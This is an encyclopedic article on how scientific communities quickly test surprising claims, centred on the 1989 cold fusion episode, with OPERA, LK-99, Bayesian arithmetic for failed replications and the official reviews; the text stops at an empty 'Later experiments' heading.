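# Rapid community verification of surprising scientific claims: cold fusion, OPERA, LK-99 and AI-generated results

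## What rapid verification means and how much a failed replication shows

Rapid community verification is the testing of a surprising scientific claim by many independent research groups within days or months of its announcement. The groups usually work from a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, and many post their own results as preprints too. Journal review is slower because referees may take months to answer, and they seldom repeat the experiment themselves. Rapid verification raises the question of how a community can judge, within weeks, a claim that contradicts what it knows. The same question now applies to AI-generated results, but the familiar cases come from physics and chemistry.

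In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, in a tabletop cell at room temperature. Laboratories in many countries tried to replicate this "cold fusion", and most specialists came to reject it. In September 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos, very light particles that pass through rock, seemed to arrive from the CERN laboratory near Geneva slightly sooner than light would. By June 2012, OPERA and three neighbouring experiments had all measured a flight time consistent with the speed of light, according to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*. In July 2023 a Seoul start-up published claims that a compound called LK-99 was a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance, at room temperature and normal pressure. By 23 August,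 dozens of replication efforts had persuaded many specialists that it was not (University of Illinois, 2023).

Journals can be slow to publish even when a claim is true. In the late 1960s a Canadian defence laboratory built a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, and a journal rejected the first paper on it as not particularly interesting. The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found that most British physicists heard of the laser from a short news item in January 1970, while the first journal article came out in June. Failed replications can be even harder to publish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* describes three independent studies that failed to reproduce the evidence for extrasensory perception that the psychologist Daryl Bem published in 2011. Four journals, including the one that had printed Bem's paper, rejected the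 studies because they were not novel.

### Kinds of test

Suppose a man tells his neighbours that his car uses two litres of petrol per 100 kilometres, while other cars its size use six.

In a *replication attempt*, an independent group repeats the claimed procedure to see whether the claimed effect appears. It counts as a replication attempt whatever the result. To test a claim about a car's fuel economy, for example, a second driver could take the same model over the same road at the same speed and measure the fuel used. Rechecking the owner's mileage log would not count. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, call an experiment that stays as close to the original as possible a "direct replication", and they want it done outside the original laboratory, where loyalty to the result is weaker. The National Academies' *Reproducibility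 and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "reproducibility" for work with the original data and code, and "replicability" for work that collects new data.

An *indirect test* checks something else that must be true if the claim is true, without repeating the procedure. For example, the claim that a car uses very little petrol can be tested without driving it, by checking whether a year of petrol receipts adds up to very little. Such a test can fail even when the claim is true. Earp and Trafimow explain that a theory yields a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction means that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. The petrol test assumes, for instance, that the owner kept every receipt. When planets strayed from the positions that astronomers had computed from Newton's theory of gravitation, the theory was sound, but the computations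 had left out bodies that nobody had yet seen.

A *null result* is a test in which the claimed effect does not appear, as when the second driver burns six litres. A *false positive* is a test that seems to show an effect that is not real, as when a fuel gauge sticks near "full". A *decisive test* is the observation after which most specialists treat the question as settled. For example, the neighbours might drain the tank, pour in two measured litres and follow the car until it stops 33 kilometres down the road. The owner could still blame the wind, and Earp and Trafimow hold that "there are no objectively decisive replications". The definition allows for this because it depends on whether specialists treat the question as settled, not on whether logic compels them to.

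### Four moments in the life of a claim

The first independent result, the decisive test, the discovery of the cause of the error, and the formal verdict can happen months apart and in almost any order, but accounts of such episodes often treat them as a single event.

OPERA is a good case for separating them because CERN dated each announcement. The claim became public on 23 September 2011. On 23 February 2012, before any other detector's flight time had been published, the OPERA team reported two possible faults in its timing equipment, one of which would have made the neutrinos look too fast and the other too slow. The first independent measurement followed on 16 March, when the team at the neighbouring ICARUS detector reported seven neutrinos, all consistent with the speed of light. CERN's research director said then that the evidence was "beginning to point" to an error of measurement,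 but he left the final verdict to new runs in May. That verdict came on 8 June, at a conference in Kyoto. To date the decisive test, a historian has to find out when specialists stopped doubting, which for many of them was probably well before Kyoto.

With LK-99, the null results came before the full explanation. Nature's *How science sleuths showed LK-99 isn't a superconductor* (2023) describes a sharp drop in resistance in the Seoul team's data that early attempts could not explain, until the Illinois chemist Prashant Jain recognised the temperature of the drop and linked it to an impurity. A community can therefore abandon a claim while part of the original evidence is still unexplained. Once the cause is found, that evidence no longer supports the claim, whereas further null results can only outweigh it.

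### The arithmetic of belief

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Under Bayes's rule, the odds after a new result are the old odds multiplied by the probability of that result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Let *s* be the chance that a true effect would appear in one competent attempt, and assume for now that a false effect never appears. An attempt is then certain to fail if the claim is false, and fails with probability 1 − *s* if it is true. One failure therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1 − *s*, and *n* independent failures multiply them by (1 − *s*)^*n*.

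| Value of *s* | 1 failure | 5 failures | 10 failures | 20 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.00001 | 10^−10 | 10^−20 |

Someone who starts at even odds and hears of five failures should end at about 3% if *s* is 0.5, and at about 37% if *s* is 0.1. It takes 33 failures of a difficult experiment (*s* = 0.1) to lower the odds as much as five failures of a moderately easy one (*s* = 0.5), so a count of failed attempts is nearly worthless without some idea of *s*. The result also depends on the starting point. After the same five failures, a sceptic who gave the claim a 1% chance would come down to 0.03% if *s* is 0.5 and 0.6% if *s* is 0.1.

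Earp and Trafimow repeat the calculation for an admirer of the original researcher, who starts with odds of 50 to 1 that the finding is true. For each of ten failed replications, they multiply the odds by a number between 0.5 and 0.8, using lower numbers for better attempts. The first failure reduces the odds to 25 to 1, the second to 20 to 1, and the tenth to 0.54 to 1, at which point the admirer should think the finding more likely false than true. If all the attempts had been as good as the best of the ten, six failures would have been enough. On either calculation, a single failure settles little. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, the report of a project that hired independent laboratories to repeat cancer experiments, likewise notes that the original may have been a false positive or the repeat may have missed a real effect.

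An experiment can also seem to show the effect when the claim is false. If this happens with probability *f*, each success multiplies the odds by *s*/*f*, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), which stays close to 1 − *s* while *f* is small. With *s* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05, one success multiplies the odds by 10 and offsets between three and four failures. With *f* = 0.25, one success only doubles the odds. If *f* equals *s*, neither outcome is evidence for or against the claim. An early report of success should therefore change opinion a great deal if the effect is hard to produce by mistake, and hardly at all if a loose wire or a dirty sample can mimic it.

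The multiplication has to include every attempt, even the unreported ones. Earp and Trafimow describe the "file drawer" in which psychologists leave their null results because journals prefer positive ones. A reader who counts only published results will therefore overrate the claim.

### Who decides what counts as a competent attempt

Much of the dispute over a failed replication is about *s*. If the claimant persuades people that a rival group botched the procedure, they will put *s* for that attempt close to zero and the multiplier close to 1, so the failure will barely count against the claim. Collins called the underlying difficulty the experimenters' regress. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, researchers need to know the correct outcome to tell whether an experiment went well, but they need a good experiment to learn the correct outcome.

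The TEA laser avoided this problem because a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke. Early gravitational-wave detectors gave no such sign, because physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should register anything. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins groups cold fusion with the detectors. He says that null results were not enough at the time, and that the critics also had to win agreement that Pons and Fleischmann were "not the right kind of scientists" for the work.

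His long-standing opponent Allan Franklin replies that scientists have rational ways to validate an experiment, such as checking the instruments and eliminating possible sources of error. This seems right when such checks are available. If a group first shows that its apparatus can detect a known effect of the claimed size, it has established a high *s*, whatever it then finds. Collins's argument still holds for new effects that are unlike anything researchers could use for calibration.

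A replication can sometimes raise *s* by improving on the original method instead of copying it exactly. In a well-known psychology experiment, students with stopwatches timed how fast people walked out of the laboratory. A later team used laser beams instead and did not find the reported effect. Earp and Trafimow argue that the better timing made the replication more valid.

### When failures are not independent

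The formula (1 − *s*)^*n* assumes that, if the claim is true, one group's failure does not make the next group's failure more likely. Under that assumption, weak results quickly add up to strong evidence. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) multiplies together the results of 20 repetitions of a psychology experiment on persistence and conscientiousness, treating them as independent. The combined Bayes factor is below 10^−26 against even a small effect, although no single repetition gave strong evidence that the effect was negligible.

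Laboratories that work from the same preprint may not be independent in this sense. *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences* concludes that many failed but well-run replications strongly suggest that a hypothesis is false, but it allows for results that depend on details of the original set-up. If the published account leaves out one of those details, every group that follows it will fail for the same reason.

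When Collins interviewed laboratories about the TEA laser in the early 1970s, he found nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. One group made what it took to be an exact copy, could not get it to work, and gave up. Collins told Physics Today years later that the circuit diagram did not show that the lead from a heavy capacitor to the top electrode had to be very short. People who had only the diagram put the capacitor on the bench, while those who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold it up near the electrode.

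A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. Let *m* be the chance that the published account omits a step without which nobody succeeds. If the claim is true, all *n* groups fail with probability *m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *s*)^*n*. With *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.5, five failures multiply the odds by 0.32, where the simple formula gave 0.03, and a hundred failures multiply them by 0.30. With *s* = 0.9, the first failure alone brings the factor to 0.37 and further failures cannot push it below 0.30, so many failures count for little more than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reproducibility of Scientific Results* makes the underlying technical point that the probability of each later failure should take the earlier ones into account. In the example with *s* = 0.5, once one group has failed, the chance that a second fails too is 0.73 even if the claim is true.

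A correct result can go unreplicated for years, as measurements on sapphire show. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University reported that its sapphire crystals rang for an extraordinarily long time once set vibrating. Their quality factor (Q), the usual measure of this, reached 400 million. According to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match these values, but nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999. The main difficulty was hanging the crystal so that the support absorbed almost no energy. The Russians used, among other things, Chinese silk thread greased with pig fat, and the exact technique was too subtle to write down. Glasgow physicists visited Moscow, a Moscow physicist came to work in Glasgow, and in June 1999 the Glasgow laboratory measured a Q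 above 100 million. One of its members later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

A few successes settled the matter here despite two decades of failure, because *s* was low for anyone without the technique and *f* was lower still. Almost any mistake makes the crystal lose energy and gives a low reading, while very little can accidentally make it ring for too long. If *s* were 0.1 and *f* 0.001, one success would cancel about 44 failures, even if the failures were fully independent. Collins proposes that experimenters report how many trials they needed before the experiment first worked and how hard it remains to repeat. Other groups could then estimate *s* before they began.

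Help from the original team can supply the missing step, but Earp and Trafimow warn that a claimant who is present may also influence the result. Successful replications that share equipment are not fully independent, and neither are failed ones that share a gap in the instructions. In November 2011 OPERA repeated its measurement with much shorter pulses of particles from CERN and recorded about 20 clean events. CERN reported that this ruled out one possible source of error and left the original conclusion unchanged. But the fault was in OPERA's timing system, which the repeat also used. ICARUS's seven neutrinos were better evidence than OPERA's 20 because ICARUS had independent timing.

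## Cold fusion, 1989

Nuclear fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged, so fusion researchers usually heat the fuel to temperatures like those inside stars, or compress it with lasers. Fleischmann, of the University of Southampton, and Pons, of the University of Utah, thought that a metal could bring the nuclei together at room temperature. They chose palladium, which can absorb almost one hydrogen atom for every palladium atom. Their fuel was deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose nucleus contains a neutron as well as a proton.

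### The cell and the announcement

The cell was an insulated glass flask filled with heavy water (water made with deuterium). A dissolved lithium compound let the liquid conduct electricity. A palladium rod in the middle served as the cathode, and a platinum wire wound around it served as the anode. The current splits heavy water into oxygen, which bubbles off at the platinum, and deuterium, part of which enters the palladium. Fleischmann and Pons (1989), in *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, estimated that compressing deuterium gas to the same effect would take more than 10^26 atmospheres. They reported that their cells gave off more heat than the current could explain. They also reported neutrons and tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen), both of which deuterium fusion produces.

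The University of Utah held a press conference on 23 March 1989, before other scientists had a paper to read. Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask*, from December 1989, attributes the haste partly to competition with Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University who had been running similar cells and had detected a few neutrons but no heat. Jones and the Utah chemists, Pons and Fleischmann, had agreed that on 24 March they would go to the airport in Salt Lake City and send both manuscripts to Nature at the same time. But on the 23rd Jones found out that the other two had already submitted their paper, which he saw as a breach of the agreement. When Nature's editor then asked the two chemists for more details, they replied that they were too busy and withdrew the manuscript.

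Fleischmann and Pons published their paper in April in the Journal of Electroanalytical Chemistry, as an eight-page preliminary note. A later list of errata restored the name of a third author, the graduate student Marvin Hawkins. The note contained tables of excess heat but no temperature readings, no figure for how much deuterium the palladium had absorbed, and no comparison with the heat from a cell of ordinary water. Fleischmann and Pons promised full experimental details elsewhere.

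### How the heat was calculated

A power supply delivers *IV* watts to the cell, where *I* is the current and *V* the voltage. Some of this energy goes into splitting heavy water, and it leaves the open cell with the escaping gases. That share is *I* × 1.54 volts, so the power left to warm the liquid is *I*(*V* − 1.54). The warm cell then loses heat to a surrounding water bath at a rate *k* × Δ*T*, where Δ*T* is the temperature difference between cell and bath. The experimenters find the constant *k* by running a small heater of known power. Once the temperature is steady,

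excess power = *k*Δ*T* − *I*(*V* − 1.54).

The published tables give enough data to work this out for one cell, whose palladium rod was 4 mm thick and 10 cm long. At 64 milliamps per square centimetre the rod carried about 0.80 amps, and the percentages in the tables imply a cell voltage of about 4.8. The supply therefore delivered 3.9 watts, of which 1.24 left with the gases and 2.65 heated the liquid. Fleischmann and Pons reported 1.75 watts of excess, so they must have inferred a total heat output of 4.4 watts.

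The calculation assumes that the deuterium and oxygen leave without recombining. If they recombine inside the cell, they release up to 1.24 watts, or 70% of the claimed excess. Fleischmann and Pons wrote that the cells needed as much additional heavy water as expected if all the gas escaped. This was the right check, but they gave no figures. Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues (1989) describe MIT's replication attempt in *Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma Ray Emission Rates* and call unmeasured recombination a significant source of error. Palladium catalyses the reaction, so the MIT group kept its rods well below the surface.

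The calculation also assumes that one thermometer gives the temperature of the whole liquid. Fleischmann and Pons relied on gas bubbles to stir their cells. In the example above, a thermometer in a warm spot would have to overstate Δ*T* by 66% to produce all of the excess alone. If all the gas recombined as well, an overstatement of 13% would be enough. Neither error alone easily explains this cell, but a modest temperature error combined with recombination could. In *Calorimetry of the palladium-deuterium-heavy water system* (1990), Fleischmann, Pons and colleagues defended the method and argued that such simple cells give accurate values if the data are fitted to a full model of the calorimeter.

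The headline claim of four watts out for one watt in came from another figure the paper lists for the same cell, an excess of 438% of the power needed to break even. That figure is the 1.75 watts divided by 0.40 watts, the power the cell would have drawn at 0.5 volts. The cell never ran at that voltage, which belonged to a different electrode reaction that Fleischmann and Pons assumed for a future design. Nathan Lewis, a chemist at Caltech, thought 0.5 volts was about six times too low, according to Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail*, from June 1989. The excess was 45% of the electricity that the cell actually consumed.

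Fleischmann and Pons claimed to have produced more than 4 megajoules of heat per cubic centimetre of palladium over 120 hours. Burning all the deuterium that a cubic centimetre of palladium can hold would yield about 17 kilojoules, less than a two-hundredth of that. Chemistry could not have supplied that much heat, so they concluded that the source had to be nuclear. The other possibility was that they had measured the heat wrongly, and researchers could check by looking for the products of a nuclear reaction.

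### The missing neutrons

When two deuterium nuclei fuse, the product almost always breaks up at once, in one of two about equally common ways. One produces helium-3 and a neutron and releases 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV), while the other produces tritium and a proton and releases 4.03 MeV (Greco, 2021, *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*). The average is 3.65 MeV, or 5.8 × 10^−13 joules. One watt is one joule per second, so a watt of fusion heat requires about 1.7 × 10^12 fusions a second. About half of these produce a neutron, giving roughly 10^12 neutrons a second per watt.

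The 4 mm rod should therefore have emitted about 1.5 × 10^12 neutrons a second. For a rod of that size at the same current, Fleischmann and Pons reported 4 × 10^4, almost 40 million times fewer. They noticed the discrepancy and attributed most of the heat to a "hitherto unknown nuclear process or processes".

The expected number of neutrons would have been lethal. A person standing one metre from the cell would have received about 12 million neutrons per square centimetre every second. Without shielding, that is a radiation dose of more than 1 gray an hour, and about 4 grays to the whole body can kill. Fleischmann and Pons ran cells for days. On the evening of the press conference the physicist David Goodstein asked a colleague at Caltech, an experienced nuclear experimenter, what he thought. "If it were true, they'd both be dead," the colleague replied, as Goodstein (1994) recalled in *Whatever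 Happened to Cold Fusion?*

Defenders answered that this calculation tests the wrong reaction. Beaudette (2005) argued that cold fusion researchers had never assumed that the textbook reaction produced the heat, and that physicists were wrong to demand neutrons in proportion to the heat. Fleischmann and Pons did propose an unknown process, but they had also offered neutrons and tritium as evidence of fusion. Without those products, the heat measurements were the only evidence left.

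Chemists at Utah suggested that the deuterium was forming helium-4 and that the metal was absorbing the energy. In ordinary fusion, helium-4 survives only about once in a million reactions, and it then emits a powerful gamma ray. In the cells, it would have had to survive nearly every time and emit no gamma ray. Goodstein explains that a metal could hardly cause this, because the nucleus is tiny compared with the distance between atoms, and the reaction is over about a billion times faster than anything can happen in the crystal, so the surrounding atoms are effectively still while it takes place.

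The helium that the Utah group reported was weak evidence because air also contains helium. At 23.9 MeV per fusion, fusion producing one watt for 120 hours would make about 10^17 helium atoms, slightly fewer than a litre of ordinary air contains. Lewis noted that air in chemistry laboratories often contains extra helium because many instruments there are cooled with liquid helium.

### The first confirmations

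Early reports from other laboratories were encouraging. Two groups at Texas A&M University measured 10 to 25% more heat coming out of their cells than energy going in, and Robert Huggins's group at Stanford University also reported an excess. Physics Today noted that all three groups saw excess heat with heavy water and none with ordinary water. This difference was the best point in their favour, since a badly placed thermometer might be expected to give false readings in both liquids, but it did not rule out a temperature error. Heavy-water solutions conduct electricity less well than ordinary ones, so the same current warms them more, and a temperature error then produces a larger false excess.

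An excess of 10 to 25% is also small enough to come from a thermometer that overstates the temperature rise by the same percentage. Walter Meyerhof, a physicist at Stanford, modelled Huggins's cell and calculated that it should have produced no excess heat. He attributed Huggins's result partly to a failure to stir. Caltech later built cells with palladium supplied by Texas A&M and found no excess heat.

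Georgia Tech researchers announced in April that they had detected neutrons, but they retracted the claim within days. They had discovered that their detector gave false readings as its temperature changed, so a warm cell could produce a signal without emitting neutrons.

Francesco Scaramuzzi's group at the Frascati laboratory near Rome tried a version without electrolysis. They put titanium shavings in pressurized deuterium gas, repeatedly changed the temperature, and looked for neutrons. The detector often registered nothing, but it recorded bursts a few times, and Scaramuzzi announced the result at a press conference on 18 April. In June the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989), which advised the US Department of Energy, collected results from the national laboratories. One team had closely followed the Frascati procedure, cooling deuterium-loaded titanium with liquid nitrogen and letting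 it warm up again, and had found no neutrons above background. This and most other tests of the Italian version concerned low levels of neutrons, so they had little bearing on whether the Utah cells could produce watts of heat.

### MIT and the gamma-ray peak

Fleischmann and Pons reported gamma-ray measurements as well as neutron counts. When a neutron from fusion slows down in water, a hydrogen nucleus can capture it and emit a gamma ray of 2.22 MeV. They published a graph with a peak near that energy, recorded above the water bath. Other physicists could therefore test the claim indirectly, by checking the graph, without building a cell.

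Richard Petrasso and his colleagues at MIT made the test in April. The published graph covered only a narrow range of energies, so they also studied a gamma spectrum that had appeared in a television broadcast. A wider spectrum is useful because natural radioactivity produces lines of known energy, which show where a peak really lies and how sharply the detector can resolve it. They then recorded the gamma rays that neutrons do produce in water. The American Physical Society summarised their conclusions in its press release *Cold Fusion, Pulsars, and Z Particles at the APS Baltimore Meeting* (1989):

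- The Utah peak was narrower than the detector could have made it.
- The spectrum lacked the bump that appears at lower energy when gamma rays scatter inside the detector.
- The neutron rate calculated from the peak was about 40 times too high.

Hawkins objected in a letter to Nature. *On the Allegations of Fraud Against Pons and Fleischmann*, published by New Energy Times, a site sympathetic to cold fusion, quotes his complaint that the television picture was a "somewhat strange approach to the collection of scientific data". His complaint about the broadcast is fair, but the narrow peak and the missing bump were also visible in the published graph. The errata also cut the top of that graph's scale from 25,000 counts to 1,000 and the recording time from 48 hours to 10.

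According to Albagli and colleagues, Fleischmann retracted the gamma-ray result and later reasserted it with the peak at 2.5 MeV. Neutron capture in water could not produce a peak at that energy, and the Utah group had no other nuclear process to explain it.

### Replication attempts at MIT, Caltech, Yale and Harwell

Researchers at MIT began running their own cells within days of the press conference. Albagli and colleagues argue that the equipment, though crude, was good enough to test a claim of this size. From the published figures, they expected at least 1.1 watts of excess heat and could have detected 0.3. Even using Utah's own low neutron count, they expected about 26,000 neutrons a second and could have detected 19. They found neither excess heat nor neutrons.

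For a second round of tests, they built a matched pair of cells, one with heavy water and one with ordinary water, and a calorimeter sensitive to about 40 milliwatts. A feedback circuit held each cell at a constant temperature, so any heat generated inside would reduce the power the heater had to supply. These cells produced no excess heat either. But the rods were only 1 mm thick, and according to Fleischmann and Pons's table, a rod of that size run at 64 milliamps per square centimetre should produce about 70 milliwatts of excess heat. That is less than twice the calorimeter's sensitivity, so the second round was a stringent test of the heat claim only at higher currents. MIT's neutron results had a much wider margin.

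The Caltech effort was the largest for which a detailed account survives. *Quest for Fusion* (1989), published in Caltech's own *Engineering & Science*, describes how two postdoctoral researchers in Lewis's laboratory started a cell on 24 March, using a newspaper article as their instructions. They wrongly guessed that the electrolyte was perchloric acid, and then that it was lithium perchlorate. The group learned the correct composition only when it received a copy of the Utah paper around the end of the month. The null results from the first week therefore provide almost no evidence about the claim, because the cells used the wrong electrolyte.

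From April onwards the Caltech group closely copied Utah's cells. They used the same electrolyte, rod size and current density, and baked the palladium to drive out gas, as Fleischmann's earlier papers described. Lewis's chemists measured heat, while the physicist Charles Barnes and his colleagues counted neutrons and gamma rays. Their neutron detector, built to study the rare reactions that occur in stars, was about 100,000 times as sensitive as Utah's. By late May the group had carried out about 50 experiments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Burst of Energy but No Fusion in Caltech Labs*. *Searches for low-temperature nuclear fusion of deuterium in palladium* (1989), the group's August paper in Nature, reports no excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium or helium.

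| Replication attempt | Cells and running time | Sensitivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, first round | Several small cells; neutron counts over 10 days | 0.3 W of heat; 19 neutrons a second | No heat or neutrons |
| MIT, second round | Matched pair of cells, 10 days | About 0.04 W of heat | No heat or fusion products |
| Caltech | About 50 experiments, the longest over 450 hours | Neutron detector about 100,000 times as sensitive as Utah's | No heat or fusion products |
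| Yale and Brookhaven | Various cells, up to two weeks | About a millionth of Utah's reported neutron rate | No neutrons or gamma rays above background |

The Caltech researchers also learned how easily a test could produce a false positive. On the first afternoon, a Geiger counter reacted whenever one researcher approached the cell, because his watch dial had radium paint on it. Later, a faulty connector produced an apparent burst of neutrons, and a dying battery in a temperature sensor made one cell seem to run hot. The chemists cheered when the neutron count rose from six to eight. The physicist Stephen Kellogg bet them pennies that it would fall back to the background level, and he always won.

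In the last week of April, Lewis's colleague Gordon Miskelly copied the Utah cell as exactly as he could from news photographs, using Pons's finger for scale. He drilled several holes in the lid to measure the temperature in different places and found that it varied, even though the gas was bubbling furiously. The Utah design could therefore give misleading readings, but the test could not establish where Pons and Fleischmann had put their thermometer or how large their error was.

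Moshe Gai of Yale and Kelvin Lynn of Brookhaven National Laboratory led a joint search for neutrons and gamma rays. They rejected any neutron that arrived with a cosmic ray, which left a background of only 1.4 counts an hour. *Upper limits on neutron and γ-ray emission from cold fusion* (1989) gives a limit at least 50 times below even the much smaller rate Jones had reported. The team suggested that cosmic rays accounted for a significant share of the neutrons it observed.

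Unlike the American groups, the British atomic research laboratory at Harwell had Fleischmann as a consultant and worked with a cell obtained from him. Harwell's David Williams described the results that spring as disappointingly negative. The laboratory stopped the work in June and published its null results in November. A missing instruction is a much less likely explanation for Harwell's failure to reproduce the effect than for the same failure at a laboratory working from newspaper photographs.

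### Baltimore, 1 and 2 May

The American Physical Society added two evening sessions on cold fusion, with about 40 talks, to its spring meeting in Baltimore. Pons and Fleischmann declined an invitation to speak. Estimates of the first evening's audience range from 1,400 (Anderson, *The Tempest In A Test Tube*) to more than 2,000 (Los Angeles Times, *Cold Fusion Dispute Boils; Panelists Ridicule Claims*).

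The Caltech theorist Steven Koonin spoke at the meeting about the probability of fusion. Nuclei can occasionally pass through the electrical barrier between them by quantum tunnelling. Jones and a colleague had calculated a rate of about 10^−70 fusions per pair per second for deuterium nuclei as far apart as they are in ordinary deuterium gas. Koonin's new calculation raised that estimate by a factor of about a hundred million, but the heat claimed in Utah would have required a rate of about 10^−10, still some 50 powers of ten higher. Koonin said that the experiment was wrong and blamed "incompetence, and perhaps delusion".

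Lewis followed with Caltech's null results, then proposed an ordinary cause for each of the Utah measurements. Unstirred liquid could explain the heat, laboratory air the helium, and chemical interference in the counting fluid the tritium. He also pointed out that the large energy gains depended on the hypothetical 0.5 volts, as Pons had conceded to a congressional committee the week before. More than half the audience left after his talk, although most of the speakers had yet to speak.

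Lewis's talk was persuasive because it combined null results with explanations for the original data, though some explanations were less certain than others. For example, Koonin and the MIT group agreed that the gamma-ray peak was not evidence of fusion, but Koonin suggested that the gamma rays came from natural radon in the building, while the MIT group doubted that the peak had the shape of a real gamma line.

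Goodstein dates the end of cold fusion as mainstream science to this session, less than six weeks after the press conference. For physicists, the Caltech talks were close to being the decisive test. Chemists heard the evidence a week later at the Electrochemical Society's meeting in Los Angeles, where Fleischmann and Pons said they no longer had confidence in their neutron measurements but stood by their heat measurements.

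Positive reports continued to come from some countries. Douglas Morrison, a physicist at CERN, told the Baltimore meeting that most groups in Western Europe had found nothing, while reports from Eastern Europe, Asia and most of South America were largely favourable. Nuclear physics does not vary by region, so the pattern probably reflects differences in equipment or in which results people chose to report. Kellogg suspected that funding agencies and administrators had pressed researchers for good news, and that laboratories with null results were keeping quiet. Argentina's atomic energy commission had one group with positive results and one with null results.

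### The defenders' replies

Many cold fusion researchers accepted that most attempts had failed, but argued that the failed attempts lacked some necessary condition. In the odds calculation, their argument implies that a competent attempt had only a small chance of success. They named three conditions in particular.

Later work by defenders of cold fusion put the threshold for excess heat at a loading of around 0.9 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. The rods in MIT's first round had reached about 0.62, and those in the second had reached 0.75. If the threshold is real, MIT's null results on heat are very weak evidence against cold fusion.

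In their original paper, Fleischmann and Pons listed excess heat for rods of three thicknesses at three currents, and all nine entries were positive. They did not report measuring the loading. If excess heat requires such a high loading, and most skilled groups fail to reach it, nine positive results out of nine are hard to explain.

Packing more deuterium into palladium does not force the nuclei unusually close together. Albagli and colleagues cite calculations for palladium holding two deuterium atoms per metal atom, well beyond what anyone had achieved. Even at that ratio, the equilibrium distance between deuterium nuclei would be about 0.2 ångströms larger than the 0.74 ångströms in deuterium gas, which does not fuse at any noticeable rate.

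**Incubation.** Some defenders said that a cell might need weeks to start producing heat. Caltech and MIT each calculated that their rods would fill with deuterium in about 33 hours. MIT's second-round cells ran for 10 days, and Caltech's longest runs lasted more than 13 times the filling time. No run, however long, could rule out that a longer one would have worked. But Fleischmann and Pons's paper did not mention weeks of waiting, and the runs it described lasted a little over 120 hours.

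**Palladium quality.** On 19 April a rumour reached the Caltech group that the palladium had to be cast for the experiment to work. A Caltech geologist lent his furnace, and the group had a cast rod by the next morning. Cells with cast palladium ran for more than 300 hours and produced nothing. The group later learned that Pons and Fleischmann had used ordinary extruded wire. Caltech had also tried palladium of 99.9% and 99.999% purity. MIT's first-round rods included metal from Johnson Matthey, the company that had lent Fleischmann and Pons their palladium.

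The strongest evidence for a special batch of palladium came from Texas A&M. *Production of tritium from D2O electrolysis at a palladium cathode* (Packham, Wolf and colleagues, 1989) reported tritium in 11 cells. A status review by Worledge (1990) noted that all 11 used palladium from a single source, and that more than 25 other cells had produced no tritium. Either a rare property of that batch or tritium contamination in it could explain this pattern. Fusion should have produced about as many neutrons as tritium atoms, which would have distinguished the two explanations. The Energy Department's panel found no such neutrons in the experiments that reported tritium.

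The best answer to all three replies was to test the cells that supposedly worked. Michael Salamon and two other Utah physicists spent six weeks in Pons's own laboratory with sensitive gamma-ray detectors. In *Fusion Claims Debunked?*, Salamon told the Los Angeles Times that they "ruled out the normal fusion channels". Nobody could blame this null result on the wrong palladium or a misread diagram. But the physicists did not check the heat, so a defender could still argue that the cells had been inactive during those weeks or that the reaction produced no gamma rays.

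Jones, who had never claimed excess heat, later tested palladium cells as well. He and his colleagues reported a null result in *Search for Neutron, Gamma and X-Ray Emissions from Pd/LiOD Electrolytic Cells*.

### The official reviews

In April 1989 the US Energy Secretary, James Watkins, asked for a panel of experts. The chemist John Huizenga and the physicist Norman Ramsey co-chaired it, and its members visited six laboratories, including those in Utah. In a July draft, the panel called the evidence for a new nuclear process unpersuasive. The final report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), followed in November.

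The panel found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would lead to a useful source of energy, or that the reported heat came from a nuclear process. Where experimenters had found neutrons, the levels were about 10^12 times too low to explain the heat. The members advised against special research centres but supported modest funding for carefully focused experiments. They estimated that American laboratories had spent about 30 million dollars testing the claim.

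Ramsey wanted to leave some room for doubt, and at his urging the panel added a preamble, which he mainly wrote. In it, the panel noted that specialists can usually confirm or disprove a simple experiment within a few months, but that even the strongest supporters of cold fusion described their results as inconsistent and not reproducible. The panel therefore could not state categorically that all the claims had been proved or disproved. This is better read as a statement about irregular effects than as the partial concession some defenders have taken it to be, since a null result cannot rule out something that appears at unpredictable times for unknown reasons. The panel also insisted on a closing statement that room-temperature fusion of this kind would contradict everything learned about nuclear reactions in the previous 50 years.

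The Energy Department reviewed cold fusion again in 2004. Its reviewers met the proponents in August, and the department published its conclusion in December. The reviewers were roughly evenly divided on whether some cells produced unexplained heat, but most were not convinced that nuclear reactions were responsible. The department judged their conclusions similar to those of 1989, although calorimeters had improved. After fifteen more years of work, the heat was still disputed, and proponents had not produced the nuclear evidence that the first panel had asked for.

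### Later experiments

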